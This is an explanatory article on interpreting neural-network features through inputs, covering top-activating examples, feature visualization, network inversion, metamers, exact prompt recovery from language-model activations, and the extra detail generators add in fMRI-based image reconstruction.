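# Explaining neural network features through inputs: when the translation is faithful and when it misleads

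## What does it mean to explain an internal feature through inputs?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of intermediate calculations. These calculations are set by training rather than written by engineers, and the field of interpretability tries to work out what they do. One of its oldest methods is to explain a component inside the network in terms of inputs. For example, a researcher might present the photographs that activate the component most strongly, an artificial image built to activate it, or a sentence describing the kind of text that activates it. Any such translation from the inside of a network into inputs, or into a description of inputs, is a projection.

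Projections are popular because people can read pictures and sentences, but that also makes projections easy to overinterpret. A projection depends on the network, the method that produced it, the data the researcher searched and the person who names the result. A convincing detail that comes from something other than the network is an artifact.

### Activations and features

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are its activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers, compares activations to neural activity in a brain because they lie between the words that go in and the words that come out, and are hard to understand.

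The positions in the list have no names, so a value of 0.71 in the first position means nothing until someone knows which inputs raise that number and what later layers do with it. Even the assignment of properties to positions can be arbitrary. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, with two properties stored in two numbers. If each property has its own number, an input with only the first property produces (1, 0). If the scheme is rotated by 45 degrees, the same input produces (0.71, 0.71). Each number now responds to both properties, but no information is lost, because rotating back restores the original pair.

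A feature is whatever part of the activations a researcher treats as one thing to be explained. The simplest choice is a single unit, or neuron. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron in a language model as one computational unit in the intermediate layer of an MLP (a standard block of these models), with a single number as its output. Early work on image networks found some units that matched recognisable concepts well and others that did not. The most famous of the second kind responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic.

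For some years the leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to overlap. On this view, the natural thing to explain is a direction, a fixed combination of units. The activation h(x) for an input x is then roughly the sum Σ ρⱼ(x)wⱼ, where wⱼ is the direction for property j and ρⱼ(x) is the degree to which x has that property.

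Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for finding such directions without naming them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation h into a longer list z in which most entries are zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = b + Dz, where b is a constant and each column of D is a feature direction. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z). The first term measures reconstruction error, Ω(z) is a penalty that keeps the list sparse, and λ sets the balance between them. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, point out that this objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which is different from recovering a specified underlying structure.

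Researchers disagree about which of these makes the best feature. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, when positive and negative activations are counted separately. If that holds up, researchers may need fewer learned dictionaries, but they would still have to ask what a projection of a neuron establishes.

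### Four families of projection

The most familiar projection is a selection of real inputs. A researcher runs a large collection of text or images through the network, records the feature's activation on each item and looks at the items with the highest activations. Anthropic found that the inputs that activated one feature of the model Claude 3 Sonnet were mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. A sparse autoencoder has too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers usually give the top examples to a language model and ask for an explanation, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes. The resulting label summarises the selected examples, so it misses whatever they leave out.

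Feature visualization builds an input instead. An optimiser starts from noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the feature's activation, until the image activates the feature strongly. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows such images for every channel in the image network GoogLeNet. A channel is a set of units that apply the same weights at different places in the picture. A related procedure starts from a whole activation and searches for an input that reproduces it, though Shu notes in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) that many different inputs may do so.

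Heat maps, also called attributions, leave the input as it is and mark the parts that matter. Grad-CAM, a method for image classifiers, combines the gradients of a class score (how fast the score changes as internal activations change) into a map of the image. For a photograph of a dog on a sofa, the map might be bright over the muzzle and ears and dark over the cushions. Researchers can also compute a map for an internal unit instead of the class score.

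The fourth option is to have a second language model, called a verbalizer, describe the activation in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one for Claude Opus 4.6 and tried it on a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit, and Claude went on to end the second line with "rabbit". The description also quoted a line about a white jacket, which appears nowhere in the couplet.

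### Three claims about a feature

People use projections to support quite different claims. In an example from Lamsiyah and colleagues, a feature may predict whether a text is positive or negative, provide a convenient way to make the model write more positively, or carry the model's own estimate of sentiment. Each of these claims needs its own test. For projections into inputs, it is useful to distinguish what drives a feature, what information it carries and what the network uses it for.

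A claim about what drives the feature is about which inputs raise its activation and which leave it low. A projection is faithful to this claim if the inputs it points to, and others like them, activate the feature, and inputs outside the description do not. People tend not to check the second condition. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label as weak evidence if it rests only on selected activating examples, moderate if it predicts activation on unseen positive and negative examples, and stronger if it also holds up on near misses and counterexamples.

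A claim about information concerns what someone could work out about the input from the activation alone. That depends on the decoder, the procedure used to read the activation. Shi and colleagues work through a case in which a single number stores two properties as h = f₁ − f₂, where each f is 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent. One simple decoder takes a positive h to mean the first property is present and a negative h to mean the second is, so it errs only when both are present and cancel out. If each property appears independently in one input out of ten, this decoder accounts for about 89% of the variance in each. The best linear decoder accounts for 50%, however common the properties are. A projection is faithful to a claim about information if a stated decoder can recover what the projection shows from the activation alone.

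A claim about how a model uses a feature is mechanistic because it concerns what the feature does in the computation that produces the output. A projection is faithful to such a claim only if later layers depend on the feature in the way the projection suggests. An activation can contain information that later layers don't depend on in this way. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, and others in which a decoder's accuracy did not necessarily track how much the information mattered to the model's behaviour.

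Whether an explanation is faithful depends on the claim it is used to support. Suppose a unit in an image classifier is labeled "dog detector". The hundred photographs that activate it most strongly all show dogs. An image generated to activate it shows muzzles and fur, and a heat map for the unit is bright on the dog and dark on the sofa. New photographs of dogs also activate it, while photographs of cats and wolves do not. This evidence supports the label as a claim about what activates the unit.

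Two copies of this network could differ only in the connections leading out of the unit. In the first, the unit has a strong connection to the output "dog". In the second, all its outgoing connections are set to zero. The copies are identical up to the unit, so the selected photographs, the built image and the unit's heat map are the same in both. (A heat map for the final output could differ, because its calculation runs through the later layers.) The second network doesn't use its dog detector, so if it still recognises dogs, it does so through other units. The same picture is faithful to the first claim in both copies, but it doesn't show in which copy the third claim is true. In less drastic variants, the unit might feed the output "leash", or only lower the score for "cat".

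The same gap appears in a milder form in trained networks. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output toward the word "John", both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

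Learning how a network uses a feature generally requires an intervention, in which a researcher changes an internal activation and measures what changes downstream. In a simple version, Liu and Deng take an input where a sparse autoencoder feature is active, set that feature to zero and leave every other component alone, which subtracts the feature's contribution from the activation. They first worked out from the model's weights which word each feature should promote, then removed 100 such features per layer in two language models. The model's raw score for the associated word changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 when they removed features of matched size that had no coherent set of associated words. Anthropic instead turned up its Golden Gate Bridge feature, and Claude's answers began to dwell on the bridge. Results like these show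 that changing a feature affects the output, but establishing what the undisturbed network does with the feature takes further evidence.

### The precedent in neuroscience

Neuroscientists distinguish two kinds of model that relate brain activity to the world. One kind, the encoding model, predicts activity from a stimulus. For example, it can take a photograph and estimate how strongly a recorded patch of cortex will respond. In a sensory experiment, an encoding model runs in the same direction as the brain's processing, from stimulus to activity.

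A decoding model predicts the stimulus, or some other variable, from brain activity. For example, a classifier might take a pattern of brain responses and return "cat" or "dog". Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) explain in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that if the decoder succeeds on recordings not used to fit it, the recorded region contains information about that distinction in a format the decoder can use. The decoder's weights are much harder to interpret than its success.

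Most projections resemble either an encoding model or a decoding model. A label based on the photographs that most activate a feature is a rough encoding model, because it predicts which stimuli will produce high activity. Verbalizers and methods that reconstruct an input from an activation are closer to decoding models. Kriegeskorte and Douglas also define "represent" strictly. A pattern of activity represents something only if its function is to convey that information to downstream regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. A working decoder doesn't meet this standard by itself, because it shows only that the information is available.

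Neuroscience met these problems first because it has long had to infer how a system works from recorded activity, without a full wiring diagram or a program to read. When physiologists found cells that responded selectively to faces, some proposed that such cells explain how the brain represents objects. Hu and colleagues describe how attention then shifted to the information that many cells carry jointly. Studies using lesions and electrical stimulation later established that face-selective cells affect the perception of faces, but did not show what computation those cells perform. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 brain imaging experiment in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in scans of a dead fish because it did not correct for the number of statistical tests. The paper also lists reverse inference, which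 means concluding from observed activity that a particular mental process is present, as a central problem of interpretation in neuroscience.

Artificial networks remove many of the practical obstacles, since a researcher with access to the model can record every activation, inspect every weight and repeat an intervention as often as needed. Interpretability research nevertheless followed a similar course. Hu and colleagues recount that researchers first found individual units in image networks that detected objects and other recognisable concepts, and that later work showed a unit's selectivity poorly predicted its importance for the task.

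## Why can many different inputs fit the same activation?

Rebuilding an input from an activation is an inverse problem, one that involves inferring a cause from its effect. Many inverse problems have no single answer. In 1902 the mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for a well-posed problem: a solution exists, there is only one, and it changes continuously with the data. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed.

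Inverting a network can fail in all three ways. Many layers end with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so no input can give such a layer an activation of −1. Researchers can choose an impossible target by accident when they edit an activation or average several, because there may be no input that produces the result.

When one input produces an activation, others usually do too. If a layer computes 100 weighted sums from 1,000 numbers, its input can change in at least 900 independent directions without changing any of the sums. These directions make up the layer's null space. ReLU discards more information, because it turns both −1 and −5 into zero. An input that produces a given activation is called a preimage of that activation, and in an image network one activation can have a continuum of preimages.

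Even when a layer has an inverse, small errors in the activation can become large errors in the reconstructed input. Suppose a layer shrinks one direction of its input by a factor of 1,000. Inverting the layer stretches that direction by the same factor, so an error of 0.01 in the activation along that direction becomes an error of 10 in the reconstruction. The inverse is still continuous, but it's of little practical use.

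### Locating brain activity from the scalp

The same problem arises in electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical potentials through electrodes on the scalp. If X lists the strengths of the possible sources in the brain and Y lists the potentials at the electrodes, then Y ≈ LX, where the matrix L describes how currents spread through the head. A recording typically has tens of electrodes, but there can be thousands of candidate sources. *Differential neural responses to rhythmic and patterned TMS protocols*, an EEG study of brain stimulation, used 15,002 candidate sources and notes that different configurations of sources can generate identical potentials on the scalp.

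More sensors would help only up to a point. In the closely related problem of locating sources from magnetic fields, even a full description of the field outside the head would not determine the currents inside it, as *Effect of spatial sampling on the resolution of the magnetostatic inverse problem* points out.

Researchers therefore have to add an assumption about what brain activity is like. *Comprehensive analysis of supervised learning methods for electrical source imaging* sets out a common approach, which is to choose the sources that minimise ‖Y − LX‖² + λR(X). The first term measures how badly the sources fit the recording. R(X) is large for sources the researcher considers implausible, and λ sets how heavily this penalty counts. *Resting-state EEG changes associated with cognitive decline in Parkinson's disease*, a systematic review, describes two popular choices. Minimum norm estimation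 picks the sources with the least total energy, while LORETA favours sources that vary smoothly across the brain, so the two can produce different maps from the same recording.

### How the prior selects an input

The standard method for inverting a network has the same form. Given an input x and the function f that computes the activation, an optimiser searches for

z* = argmin d(f(z), f(x)) + R(z)

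where d measures the distance between two activations. R is a prior, because it ranks the candidate inputs before anyone looks at how well they fit. In the language of probability, if R(z) is the negative logarithm of how probable z is, and d plays the same role for errors in the activation, then z* is the most probable input given the activation.

A unit with two inputs shows how the prior affects which input is selected. Suppose the unit computes x₁ + 2x₂ and its activation is 2. Every input of the form (0.4 + 2t, 0.8 − t) gives exactly this activation, because the direction (2, −1) spans the unit's null space. If the prior is used only to choose among inputs that fit exactly, one that favours a small sum of squares selects (0.4, 0.8). A sparse prior, which favours a small sum of absolute values, selects (0, 1), and a prior that favours equal values selects (2/3, 2/3).

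If x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, the minimum-norm solution is a dark grey pixel beside a light grey one, the sparse solution is a black pixel beside a white one, and the equal-values solution is a flat grey patch. Someone who saw only the sparse solution might conclude that the unit detects edges. But all three fit the activation exactly, so the differences between them come entirely from the prior.

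In practice, the prior usually makes the fit less exact. If the minimum-norm prior gets the same weight as the squared error, the optimiser returns (1/3, 2/3), which gives the unit an activation of only 5/3. A stronger prior can therefore make a picture look better but match the activation less closely.

### Image reconstructions and their smoothness

This trade-off appeared in early work on image networks. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) inverted every layer of a close copy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. They started from random noise and changed the pixels by gradient descent until the activations matched those of the original image. Their prior penalised extreme pixel values and total variation, which measures differences between neighbouring pixels.

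Reconstructions from the early layers nearly matched the original photograph, and those from the later convolutional layers were increasingly fuzzy. The method produced five clearly different reconstructions of a single image from the last layer, which has 1,000 numbers, one for each class. Reconstructions of a flamingo from the deepest layers contained several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and scales. Mahendran and Vedaldi interpreted this variety as evidence about the network. If images with flamingos in different places all fit the same activation, then the activation does not determine where the flamingo is.

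The appearance of the reconstructions depended heavily on the smoothness penalty. At the last layer, the average error was 8.5% with the strongest penalty Mahendran and Vedaldi tested and 5.3% with one a hundred times weaker. They used the strong penalty for the deeper layers because it gave images that people could interpret, and they say they preferred to choose its strength by eye. When they lowered it considerably, the reconstructions were still very accurate but barely resembled natural images. The smooth look of the published pictures therefore comes from the penalty, and the noisier pictures matched the activation better.

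Researchers can also train a second network to do the inversion. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) recovered the colours and rough contours of images this way, even from the predicted class probabilities. A trained network has a prior learned from its training images, and a modern image generator has a much richer one.

Inverting a whole network also makes it hard to see where information was lost, since the result mixes the effects of every layer and the prior. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, instead measure how much of each layer's input can be rebuilt from that layer's output. They fit a linear decoder that uses a convolutional layer's output to predict X, the small patch of numbers the layer reads at one position. With X̂ as the decoder's prediction,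 they compute R² = 1 − MSE(X, X̂)/Var(X) on new images. A value of 1 means the decoder rebuilds the patch perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than guessing the average patch.

In seven of the nine networks, layers that read more than one position at a time scored close to 1 at the start of the network but only 0.1 to 0.4 at the end. The amount of compression predicted the score more consistently than depth did. For example, a layer that reads a 3 × 3 patch with 128 channels and returns 128 numbers compresses 1,152 numbers into 128. This loses little information if the patches vary in only a few directions, but more if they vary in many. Layers that expanded their input kept almost all of it, even deep in the network.

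Spiridonov and colleagues also replaced the trained weights of each layer with random ones. The difference between trained and random weights varied across architectures, so a low score does not by itself mean that training caused the layer to discard something. The scores are also lower bounds, since larger decoders recovered more from layers with a real bottleneck.

### Images that match for the network and not for people

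A more direct way to study preimages is to leave out the prior. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did this with human observers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In perception research, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations in a model as a natural image or sound.

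Feather and colleagues started each metamer from white noise and adjusted it until its activations at a chosen layer matched those of a photograph. They kept a metamer only if the model gave it the same class as the photograph and if, on three measures, their activations matched far better than those of random pairs of training images. People then sorted the photographs and the metamers into 16 categories.

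People easily recognised metamers from early layers. For metamers from the latest layers of all ten standard image models, human recognition fell to near chance and many of the images looked like noise, although the models still classified them as well as the originals. The same thing happened with image models trained without labels and with speech models, where people had to pick the spoken word from 793 options. The metamers' activations typically correlated almost perfectly with those of the originals, and the remaining variation did not predict which metamers people recognised, so poor matching does not explain the result.

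Adding a total variation penalty made the metamers of AlexNet more recognisable, but still much less recognisable than natural images. Training the model on images with small, deliberately misleading changes helped more. This training changes the network, and therefore the set of preimages, whereas the penalty only changes which preimage the search finds.

These experiments show that the set contains images people cannot recognise, but they don't show what a typical member looks like. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compared metamers with images found by a search that does not use gradients. For the late layers of standard networks, the images from this search were farther from the original photograph than the metamers were, but other networks recognised them far more often. The preimages a researcher sees therefore depend on the search procedure as well as the explicit prior.

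Some of the strangeness is also specific to individual models. Feather and colleagues found that people were more likely to recognise a metamer if other models recognised it too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) built on this finding by optimising images for several networks together, switching between them every few steps. With suitable settings, the results looked natural and were recognisable, even for late layers. Matching several networks at once removes preimages that fit only one of them, so the images look better but no longer show what a single network treats as equivalent.

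In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) deliberately sampled the null spaces. They worked backwards from a desired set of class scores, such as a high probability for the digit 7 and low probabilities for the others. At each layer they undid the nonlinear function, found an input that gives the required weighted sums, and added a random vector from the layer's null space, which leaves those sums unchanged. They ignored directions that the layer shrinks too much, to keep the inverse stable. Finally, they ran the image through the network to check it.

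They tried this on small networks trained to read handwritten digits. A digit image has 784 pixels and the network has 10 outputs, so even a one-layer network has a null space of at least 774 dimensions. The images for the one-layer network still looked somewhat like digits. The images for the two-layer and six-layer networks looked completely random, but the networks gave the intended digit a probability of at least 0.9 and every other digit at most 0.1. Another procedure starts from a random image and solves for the desired output. It gave similar results on two vision transformers, a more modern kind of image network.

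Pattichis and colleagues matched only the final scores, which is a much looser requirement than matching all the activations in an inner layer. Their images are therefore evidence about which inputs receive a given classification, but may produce quite different activations in the inner layers.

### Using the original forward pass

Shu proposes source-grounded inversion, which uses both the activation and the forward pass that produced it. As a baseline, Shu ran the usual search on 16 images with the image network ResNet18, three times from different starting points. The activations of the resulting images had a cosine similarity of 0.958 with the target, where 1 is a perfect match in direction, but the images had a similarity of only 0.035 with the originals and 0.101 with each other.

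Source-grounded inversion starts with backpropagation, the procedure that computes how each earlier number affects a later one. Backpropagation correctly traces which inputs affect the activation, but the values it sends back to them are the wrong size. In the two-input unit, the derivatives are 1 and 2, so sending the activation of 2 backwards gives (2, 4). This has the same direction as the minimum-norm solution, but using it as an input would produce an activation of 10. Dividing by 5 corrects it to (0.4, 0.8).

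A single number can't make this correction in a network, so Shu fits a matrix instead. At each stage, the method collects the gradient signals R and the true activations H for a set of calibration images. It then computes the linear map that best predicts H from R, separately for each spatial frequency. This map, called a Wiener map, is G = S_HR(S_RR + λI)⁻¹, where S_HR and S_RR are averages of the products of H with R and of R with itself. The method next uses the derivatives of the original forward pass to check how well the estimate accounts for the next layer, and a second fitted map corrects part of the remaining error. Repeating these steps back to the input produces a picture in one pass, without a search. For the 16 test images, the similarity between the reconstructions and the originals was 0.939.

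The controls suggest that the derivatives, rather than the activation, may account for much of that large apparent improvement. Shu combined the activation from image A with the derivatives from the forward pass of image B. On ResNet18, the result had a similarity of 0.939 with B and 0.034 with A, so it was almost unaffected by which image supplied the activation. The derivatives can carry a great deal of information about an image because they depend on which ReLU units the image switches on. The activation had more influence in the vision transformer ViT-B/32, where the similarity was about 0.25 with the image that supplied the activation and 0.10 with the image that supplied the derivatives.

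Shu does not treat similarity to the original as proof that an inverse is correct, and regards the forward pass as a legitimate part of what the method explains. Two further controls support the view that the pictures are not just copies. Setting the target activation to zero always gives a blank result, and selecting different channels gives different pictures. The blank result follows from the design, because linear maps without a constant term turn zero into zero. It rules out a fixed template, but information could still enter through the derivatives. A clear picture of the original on ResNet18 is therefore poor evidence that the activation alone carries the picture's details.

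In place of an explicit prior over images, the method assumes that the gradient signal predicts the activation well enough through a linear map and that the calibration images are representative. For the two-input unit, the answer depends on the calibration data. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in that data, the fitted map returns (2/3, 2/3) for an activation of 2. If x₁ is always zero, it returns (0, 1). The equal-values and sparse priors gave the same answers, but here the preference comes from the data. In Shu's experiments, raising the number of calibration images from 512 to 4,096 increased the similarity for ViT-B/32 from 0.129 to 0.702 without changing the network being explained.

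### When the input can be recovered exactly

Language models seem to be a counterexample to this. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer language model, different prompts almost always lead to different activations, a property called injectivity. The theorem covers all prompts up to the model's maximum length and applies to the final activation at the last token (a word or part of a word). It assumes smooth activation functions, initial weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, the probability that any two prompts share an activation is zero.

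The result is compatible with ill-posedness because prompts are discrete. Suppose the two-input unit accepts only whole numbers. With weights 1 and 2, the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1) still collide, since both give 2. If the second weight is √2 instead, no two pairs of whole numbers give the same value. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range is irrational with probability one, so collisions almost never occur.

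The proof uses a similar argument. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their activations is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is smooth, and it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights at which the distance is not zero, so it is not zero everywhere. They also show that gradient descent cannot concentrate a spread-out distribution of weights on a set with no volume. Someone can still build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same initial vector.

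The guarantee no longer holds if the inputs can be arbitrary vectors instead of tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) describes typical language models as non-invertible in the strict sense but invertible when the inputs are suitably restricted. In the inversion objective, restricting inputs to token sequences is an extreme prior that allows every valid prompt and rules out all other inputs.

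Nikolaou and colleagues also tested for collisions by comparing the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none in any of the six models. Their algorithm, SipIt, recovers the text from the activations. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the activation at the first position, then does the same for each later token, using gradients to choose promising candidates. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. SipIt needs the activations at every position, though the theorem implies that the last one is enough in principle. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm that uses only the last activation to future work.

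Different prompts can also have activations so close together that a small error makes them hard to tell apart, even if no two are identical. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest activations were only 0.001 apart. SipIt is certain to work only if the error in each activation is less than half the distance between the activations of the two closest candidates for that token.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that if a method fails to find part of the prompt in these activations, the cause is not missing information. That result is useful, but it also limits what exact recovery can explain. The theorem applies to a model with random weights, before training, so recovering a prompt cannot distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. It cannot distinguish the layers either, because a perfect inverse returns the same prompt from each of them.

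Recovering a prompt exactly from activations also doesn't show which parts of the prompt matter. Suppose the two-input unit has weights 1 and 2.001. The inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1) then give 2 and 2.001, so a precise enough decoder can tell them apart. But if the next layer depends only on whether the value is above 1.5, both inputs have the same effect on it. Similarly, a model might receive the prompt "My aunt told me on Tuesday that the capital of France is" and answer "Paris". An exact inverse of its activations returns "Tuesday" along with "France", whether or not the day affected the answer. A verbalizer that recovered the prompt would have the same limitation. Testing whether the model uses the day requires an intervention, or at least a second prompt that names a different day.

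## How much of a realistic reconstruction comes from the generator?

The smoothness penalty in early reconstructions visibly blurs the result. An image generator trained on a large collection of photographs is a much stronger prior, and the details it adds look like parts of a photograph. Attempts to reconstruct what people see from brain scans are a good test of how much the generator adds, because the experimenter knows which picture the person was looking at.

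The scans use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of the brain called voxels. Most recent methods work in two steps. A translator, often a linear regression, predicts latent features from the voxels. These features are an artificial network's activations for the picture. A generator then turns the predicted features into an image. This division is practical because scans are much scarcer than pictures, and the generator can learn what photographs look like without any brain data. It also lets the generator add details that the scan provides no evidence for.

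### Moving to a different dataset

In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) re-ran StableDiffusionReconstruction, developed by Takagi and Nishimoto, and Brain-Diffuser, developed by Ozcelik and VanRullen. Both methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. They predict features for a rough first image, along with features from CLIP, a network that assigns similar numbers to a picture and a matching caption. The diffusion model then reworks the rough image, guided by the CLIP features. Both methods need captions only for training.

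Both methods were developed on the Natural Scene Dataset (NSD), which has up to 30,000 scans from each of eight people looking at everyday photographs. Ozcelik and VanRullen report in *Natural scene reconstruction from fMRI signals using generative latent diffusion* (2023) that Brain-Diffuser captured most of the layout and meaning of the test pictures, but not all their pixel-level details. For one photograph, it produced a commercial plane on a runway, facing right under a blue sky, from the scans of each of the four people tested. Shirakawa and colleagues also got good results on this dataset with Brain-Diffuser, and slightly weaker results with StableDiffusionReconstruction.

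Shirakawa and colleagues then tested both methods on Deeprecon, a dataset whose 1,200 training photographs share no categories with its test photographs. The test set also includes 40 artificial images, such as plain geometric shapes. Deeprecon had no captions, so they paid crowd workers to write five for each training picture. The reconstructions still looked realistic but matched the originals much less closely. Even when the person had seen a plain shape, the methods produced realistic pictures that looked very different. An older method without text features, iCNN, gave faithful results on both datasets.

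Deeprecon has only about 8,000 scans per person, so the comparison alone doesn't show that overlap between training and test pictures explains the difference. Two further analyses of NSD support that explanation. Shirakawa and colleagues found that the CLIP caption features of NSD's pictures form about 40 clusters, each of which they could describe with a word such as "giraffe" or "tennis", and that the training and test pictures largely share these clusters. When they removed a whole cluster from the training data, the translator often failed to assign any of that cluster's test pictures to it. A control translator trained on the same number of examples from all clusters did much better.

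Shirakawa and colleagues also tested whether StableDiffusionReconstruction needed the right brain activity. They shuffled the values of each voxel across the test pictures, which destroyed the link between a scan and the picture the person had seen. They then generated five images and kept the one most similar to the test picture, as in Takagi and Nishimoto's paper. Some of the selected images were convincing. The information about the test picture came from the selection step, which uses that picture to choose the best image.

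As a rough example, if each image came at random from one of 40 equally common kinds of scene, five attempts would include the right kind about 12% of the time. That would supply plenty of good examples for a figure but would not make most reconstructions good. The original Brain-Diffuser study did not select images this way, so the shuffling result does not apply to it.

### Output dimension collapse

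Shirakawa and colleagues trace much of the failure to a property of the translator that they call output dimension collapse. Suppose training picture i has latent features yᵢ. A ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, predicts the features for a new scan as

ŷ = Σ mᵢyᵢ

where the coefficients mᵢ depend on how the new scan relates to the training scans. Every prediction is therefore a weighted sum of features from the training pictures, whatever the person is looking at.

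For example, suppose there are three latent features, one each for giraffes, planes and triangles. If the training set contains only giraffes, with features (1, 0, 0), and planes, with features (0, 1, 0), then every prediction has the form (m₁, m₂, 0). A scan of someone looking at a triangle will still produce a mixture of giraffe and plane, and a strong generator will turn that mixture into a realistic picture.

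The same thing happens when the training set is varied but small. Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) point out in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* that 1,200 training pictures can span at most 1,200 dimensions, while the latent features they used have about a million. They calculated the smallest error possible for predictions within that span, which requires no brain data, and compared it with the error of actual predictions from scans. This minimum made up 70% of the total error for natural images and 40% for artificial ones. Better scans could not have removed it unless the translator or the training pictures also changed.

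With more training pictures than latent dimensions, the span may no longer exclude anything. But the regression penalty still pulls predictions toward the directions most common in the training data, so a large but clustered dataset can restrict them in a similar way. In simulations by Shirakawa and colleagues, adding clusters without adding examples eventually let a translator identify a cluster it had never seen. The number of clusters required grew roughly in proportion to the number of latent dimensions, which is encouraging because filling the whole feature space would require exponentially many examples.

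A sparse translator can avoid the strict limit by choosing a different set of voxels for each latent feature. But Otsuka and colleagues found that this brought only a modest improvement on real scans, and none when the latent features came from CLIP. Based on their analysis, measurement noise now appears to be the larger obstacle.

### Realism as evidence

People tend to trust a realistic reconstruction, and Shirakawa and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why this used to be reasonable. Let T mean that the output is truthful and R that it looks realistic. Then

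P(T | R) = P(R | T)P(T) / [P(R | T)P(T) + P(R | not T)P(not T)]

The paper gives this argument without numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose 30% of outputs are truthful, and 90% of truthful outputs look realistic. If only 1% of untruthful outputs look realistic, then seeing a realistic image raises the probability that it is truthful from 0.3 to about 0.97. With a strong generator, 90% of untruthful outputs might look realistic too, in which case realism provides no evidence and the probability stays at 0.3.

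For plain shapes, realism can even be evidence against a reconstruction, because an accurate picture of a black triangle doesn't look like a photograph. If only 5% of accurate reconstructions look photographic, compared with 90% of inaccurate ones, a photographic result lowers the probability that the reconstruction is accurate from 0.3 to about 0.02. Simple shapes are therefore a useful test of a method developed on photographs.

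Numerical scores can have similar problems. A common measure, pairwise identification, is how often a reconstruction is more similar to the correct picture than to another picture from the test set. If the test set has k equally common categories and a method recovers the category perfectly but nothing else, it will be correct in every comparison between categories and, on average, half of those within a category. Its expected score is therefore 1 − 1/(2k), which is 75% with two categories and 95% with ten.

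The score is even less informative if it uses the same features that the method was built to match. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025) show this in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, a reanalysis of a study that reconstructed imagined pictures. They generated images using only the CLIP features decoded from brain activity. The images differed substantially from the targets but still scored about 75% on pairwise identification in CLIP's feature space. The score fell to nearly 50%, which is chance, when the comparison used pixel correlation instead.

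### Measuring the contribution of brain activity

*BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests this more directly by restricting the brain data and measuring how much worse the reconstructions become. It trains a linear map to compress each scan to L numbers, and the rest of the method receives only those numbers. Brain-Diffuser normally uses about 14,000 voxels. With L = 50, it kept 75% of its original performance on DreamSim (a measure of perceptual similarity), 95% on CLIP similarity, 89% on pixel correlation and 100% on a measure of structural similarity. About 16 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the 50 numbers.

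Sixteen dimensions can still carry a lot of information. If each could take just three distinguishable values, there would be about 43 million combinations, more than enough to choose among many kinds of scene and layout. But a detailed photograph has far more than 16 independent properties, so the generator must infer most of them from the rest of the picture or from what photographs usually look like. The result also measures only how much of the recorded signal this method needs to get its score, not how much visual information the brain has.

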